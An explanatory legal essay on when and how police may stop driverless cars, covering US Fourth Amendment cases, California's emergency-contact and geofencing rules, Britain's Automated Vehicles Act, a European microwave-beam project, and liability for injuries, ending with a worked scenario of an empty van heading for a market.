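In March 2001, a sheriff's deputy in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for driving at 73 mph in a 55 mph zone. Harris fled at more than 85 mph. After nearly 10 miles, another deputy, Timothy Scott, rammed Harris's car from behind. The car left the road and overturned, leaving Harris paralysed in all four limbs.

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court cleared the deputy by eight votes to one. The Court weighed the risk to Harris against the danger he posed to others. It considered the number of lives at risk and who was to blame, since Harris had chosen to flee and the people he might have hit were innocent. It rejected fixed conditions for using deadly force, such as a warning, and asked only whether the deputy had acted reasonably.

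The majority concluded that police may end a dangerous high-speed chase that threatens bystanders, even at the risk of killing the fleeing driver. Justice Breyer joined the opinion but called this rule "too absolute", and Justice Ginsburg wrote that courts should also consider whether there was a safer way to stop the vehicle. Justice Stevens dissented, partly because the police had Harris's number plate and could have arrested him later. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court added that judges must consider the whole encounter, not just the moment an officer used force.

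### Passengers, empty cars and crowds

Harris's guilt counted heavily against him, but someone who has booked a robotaxi is as innocent as the pedestrians around it. The decision then depends mainly on how many people each option endangers, and how badly. Suppose ramming a car gives each of its two passengers a 10% chance of dying, an average of 0.2 deaths. If the car has a 50% chance of reaching a crowd and killing four people, leaving it alone would cause an average of two deaths. If it is on an almost empty road and has a 1% chance of killing one person, ramming it would cause 20 times as many deaths on average as waiting. The U.S. Supreme Court said there was no obvious way to quantify such risks, so a judge would not rely on this kind of calculation alone.

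Two of the arguments against Harris apply less well to a driverless car. He had ignored sirens and flashing lights for miles, but a robotaxi may miss a police signal because of an ordinary fault. The justices also doubted that he would have slowed down if the police had stopped chasing him, because he might have suspected a trap. A driverless car may drive the same way whether or not the police follow it.

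Passengers' right to sue is partly unsettled. In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), police gunfire ended a chase, and the driver and passenger died. The Supreme Court left open whether a passenger hurt by force aimed at the driver has a Fourth Amendment claim. A driverless car has no driver, so police who knowingly stop one with a passenger aboard would find it harder to argue that they meant to stop only someone else.

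If the car is empty, the police seize only property. The owner still has rights, and the balancing test in *Scott*, which comes from a 1983 case about luggage, also applies to property. But damage to a car will rarely outweigh a serious danger to life. Police can therefore justify more force against an empty car, provided they have good reason to believe it is empty and do not endanger people outside it.

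A car heading for a crowd justifies the most force, but the method must also be likely to work. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed that ramming Harris's car was certain to end the danger. A car stalled by a beam may still coast into the crowd, so the beam might expose a passenger to serious risk without protecting anyone.

Courts would have to decide whether a company's stop command counts as police action. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it would not normally apply when a company stops one of its cars on its own initiative. If the company acts at the police's request, passengers could argue that it was working for the police and that the police had therefore seized them.

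### California's emergency rules

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies with driverless cars on the road to keep a free telephone line for emergency officials, including police and dispatchers. A remote operator must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. Each car also needs a two-way voice link to remote staff. If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must have access to it.

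Emergency officials may also order a company to keep its cars out of an area by sending an "emergency geofencing message", which specifies the area and how long the order lasts. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that the emergency provisions in the state's matching regulations took effect on 1 July 2026.

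California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), makes the order sound stricter than the regulation does. It says that cars may not enter the area and that any inside must leave, but the regulation's definition of the area says only that the company must issue the direction to its fleet. The department changed the definition after critics said the draft went beyond the statute, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

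These time limits are better suited to a long fire than to a car that could reach a crowd within a minute. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 420 metres in the 30 seconds allowed for answering the phone, and nearly 1.7 kilometres in the two minutes allowed for directing the fleet.

Goods vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from the voice-link and override requirements, but not from the telephone line and geofencing rules. A hijacked heavy lorry could do more damage than a car, yet police may have fewer ways to contact its operator or move it.

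Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), gives the starting date as 1 July 2026. According to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the company must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute it. It gives the state a record of bad driving but does not stop the car at the time.

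California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department shrink a company's fleet, limit where and when it operates, or suspend the company's permit immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. Companies must also certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting intrusions and false commands, and describe what happens if the communication link fails.

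All these rules depend on a company having a permit it wants to keep and still being able to control its cars. If an intruder has locked the operator out, its staff may answer the phone within seconds but be unable to stop the car. A criminal who has built a driverless car at home has neither a permit nor an emergency line for police to call.

### The federal letter of July 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has found that even ordinary driverless cars often fail to respond properly to emergency crews. In a letter to developers dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or did not react to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and told companies to focus on fixing the problem.

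In the letter, NHTSA promised to meet with developers by the end of July and warned that it would use its existing enforcement powers. The letter created no new rule and gave police no new power to stop a car. The accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says NHTSA had started work on national performance standards and new safety guidance but had finished neither.

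### Britain's unused powers

Under section 57 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, anyone who could lawfully order a driver to stop may give the same order to a self-driving vehicle's own equipment. The order must be one that the equipment "could reasonably be expected to receive and react to". An officer's hand signal might qualify if the car is designed to recognise it. Jamming or a microwave beam probably would not, because neither communicates an order.

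Section 58 would let a police officer or vehicle examiner seize a vehicle, using reasonable force if necessary. They would have to reasonably suspect that the vehicle was, for example, committing a traffic infraction or endangering the public with nobody in control. They would also have to reasonably think that seizing it was necessary to stop the problem or identify those responsible. This power would not depend on the operator's cooperation, but the police would still need a practical way to stop the vehicle.

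Neither power appears to be in force. The parts of the act that took effect in January and May 2026 do not include sections 57 and 58, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* and *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Section 58 also cannot be used until the government makes regulations on what happens to seized vehicles, including how owners can recover them.

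In the meantime, police in England and Wales can rely on the Criminal Law Act 1967, which allows anyone to use reasonable force to prevent a crime. It would apply more clearly to a van that a criminal had sent to attack people than to a faulty one.

### Who may use a microwave beam?

The European car-stopping project SAVELEC found no significant legal barriers to police use of its beam, provided that its safety results held, according to the final report published by CORDIS. Its main legal test was "reasonableness of means", which resembles the American balancing test. The project partners considered a beam more appropriate than existing methods because it was meant to stop a car without injuring anyone.

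That conclusion is less certain for a driverless car, because nobody is there to steer and brake if the beam also disrupts its computer. Police may also use a method more often if it seems harmless. If they used the beam to stall cars they would otherwise have followed at a distance, it could cause more accidents overall, even if each use were safer than ramming.

The project proposed controls on the device's use, its transport and storage, and its tracking and remote control, so that only authorised personnel could use it. These controls would make a stolen device harder to use, and the tracking data could help investigators work out whether police had switched on a beam near someone who was later injured.

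SAVELEC also collected arguments for and against using the device in six scenarios and tried three kinds of computer model to help weigh them. It planned one tool for training and another for decisions in the field. Such a tool could remind an officer to check for pedestrians, but a court would still judge whether the officer's decision was reasonable.

The partners applied exposure limits from ICNIRP, an international commission on radiation protection. Children on the pavement determined the maximum field, so a legal limit based only on the people inside the car would allow too strong a field. The partners noted that above 1 gigahertz, limits on the energy the body absorbs may be stricter than limits on the field.

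These limits protect body tissue but not medical implants, so a beam that meets them could still disturb a pacemaker. The project's ethics advisers discussed medical devices, but CORDIS lists no separate limit for them. Police would therefore need evidence of the beam's effect on pacemakers as well as proof that it met the general exposure limits.

### Liability when the wrong person is hurt

A disabled car may hit a pedestrian, or the beam used to disable it may affect a pacemaker or another vehicle. In the United States, the victim's claim against the officer depends partly on what the officer meant to stop. The Supreme Court gave the example of an empty police car that slips its brake and pins a passer-by against a wall. The passer-by probably has an ordinary injury claim but has not suffered a Fourth Amendment seizure.

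The police would probably not have seized a pedestrian hit by a stalled van, or someone whose pacemaker failed near the beam, because they did not mean to stop either person. An officer who deliberately stalls the wrong car does seize its occupants, even if the choice was an honest mistake. A second car that stalls because it happens to be in the beam is harder to classify. The officer used the beam intentionally but did not mean to stop that car, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

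Even a victim with a constitutional claim may not be able to recover damages from the officer. Under qualified immunity, the victim has to show that the officer violated a right that was already "clearly established" in similar circumstances. Since there are no decisions on microwave beams and driverless cars, officers could often argue that the law was unclear.

A police agency is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, for instance if it issued beam devices without training anyone to use them. A negligence claim under state law may be easier, but many states give police some immunity. California protects agencies that have a suitable pursuit policy and regular training from some claims over crashes involving fleeing suspects. It is uncertain whether this protection would cover a crash involving a driverless van.

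The company operating the car may share the blame if it ignored a known security weakness or failed to answer the emergency line. The California DMV requires companies to show that they can pay for injuries and damage their cars cause, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. This makes it more likely that a victim who wins a claim will be paid, but the victim still has to prove that the company was responsible. The company could argue that the car would have stopped safely if the police had not disabled its computer.

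The maker of the beam device could be liable if the device was defective or came with inadequate warnings, for example if the maker advertised a narrow beam but the device also stalls cars in the next lane. The carmaker has to design for the radio fields a car is normally exposed to, but a court may not expect it to make a car safe against a police weapon.

In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) that police can be liable in negligence when their own actions foreseeably injure a bystander. Officers arresting a suspected drug dealer had knocked over an elderly woman in the street. The same principle could apply to a pedestrian hit by a van that police had stalled.

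Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force, according to *Liability to Licensing* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. When an insured vehicle covered by the act causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay and can then claim against whoever was responsible. A court might have to decide whether a van was still "driving itself" after a beam had disabled its computer.

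### Private people in an emergency

A lorry driver might block the road before the police arrive. The Fourth Amendment does not normally restrict private people, but they lack an officer's qualified immunity. Many American states recognise a defence of necessity for someone who reasonably damages property to prevent a greater harm. This defence is stronger for a driver who blocks a van heading for a crowd than for one who rams a robotaxi because it stopped in an awkward place.

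A private person who switches on a jammer breaks radio law, whatever the motive. In Britain, tampering with a vehicle's mechanism is an offence only if done without lawful authority or reasonable cause. Digital Policy Alert reports that since January 2026 the offence has also covered self-driving equipment and its software. Someone who disabled a van to save lives would have a good argument for reasonable cause, but curiosity about whether a hack works would not be enough.

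### An empty van approaching a street market

Suppose an unoccupied delivery van in California is travelling at 50 km/h towards a street market 1 kilometre away. It has run a red light and ignored an officer's signal to stop. At that speed, it will reach the market in 72 seconds.

Legally, the officer needs good reason to believe that the van will not stop by itself and that nobody is inside. Whether the van is faulty or hijacked does not matter, because the danger to the market is the same. If a passenger turns out to be lying on the floor, a court will ask whether the officer's mistake was reasonable.

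The officer should then look for a safer way to stop the van. If a dispatcher calls the operator at once and staff take the full 30 seconds to answer, the van will be about 580 metres from the market. If the staff then send a stop command and the van does not stop, the officer has strong evidence that force is necessary. If the van had started only 300 metres away, it would have reached the market in 22 seconds, and a court would probably not expect the officer to wait for an answer.

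The officer has a lawful microwave device, and a lorry driver nearby has offered to park across the road. With its motor off, the van could coast 100 to 200 metres with nobody steering, so the officer would have to stall it at least 200 metres before the market. That leaves about 28 seconds after the call. If the lorry can get into position in time and its driver can get clear, blocking the road is easier to justify than using the device, because it is more likely to stop the van and does not expose people along the street to the beam.

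Suppose the lorry cannot get there in time, and the officer uses the beam. The van stalls, veers onto the pavement and breaks a cyclist's leg. The van's owner would have little chance of winning a Fourth Amendment claim, because saving lives outweighs the damage to an empty vehicle. The cyclist would probably have to sue for negligence. The court would consider whether the police could have cleared the street, whether the operator had secured the van and whether the beam's maker had warned that the steering might fail.

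The van's records may help to settle this. The California DMV requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, which is roughly the last 400 metres at 50 km/h, and the data must be kept for three years. The data could show whether the van detected the cyclist and when its sensors failed, but investigators would probably need the operator's server logs and the van's software to find out who had been controlling it.
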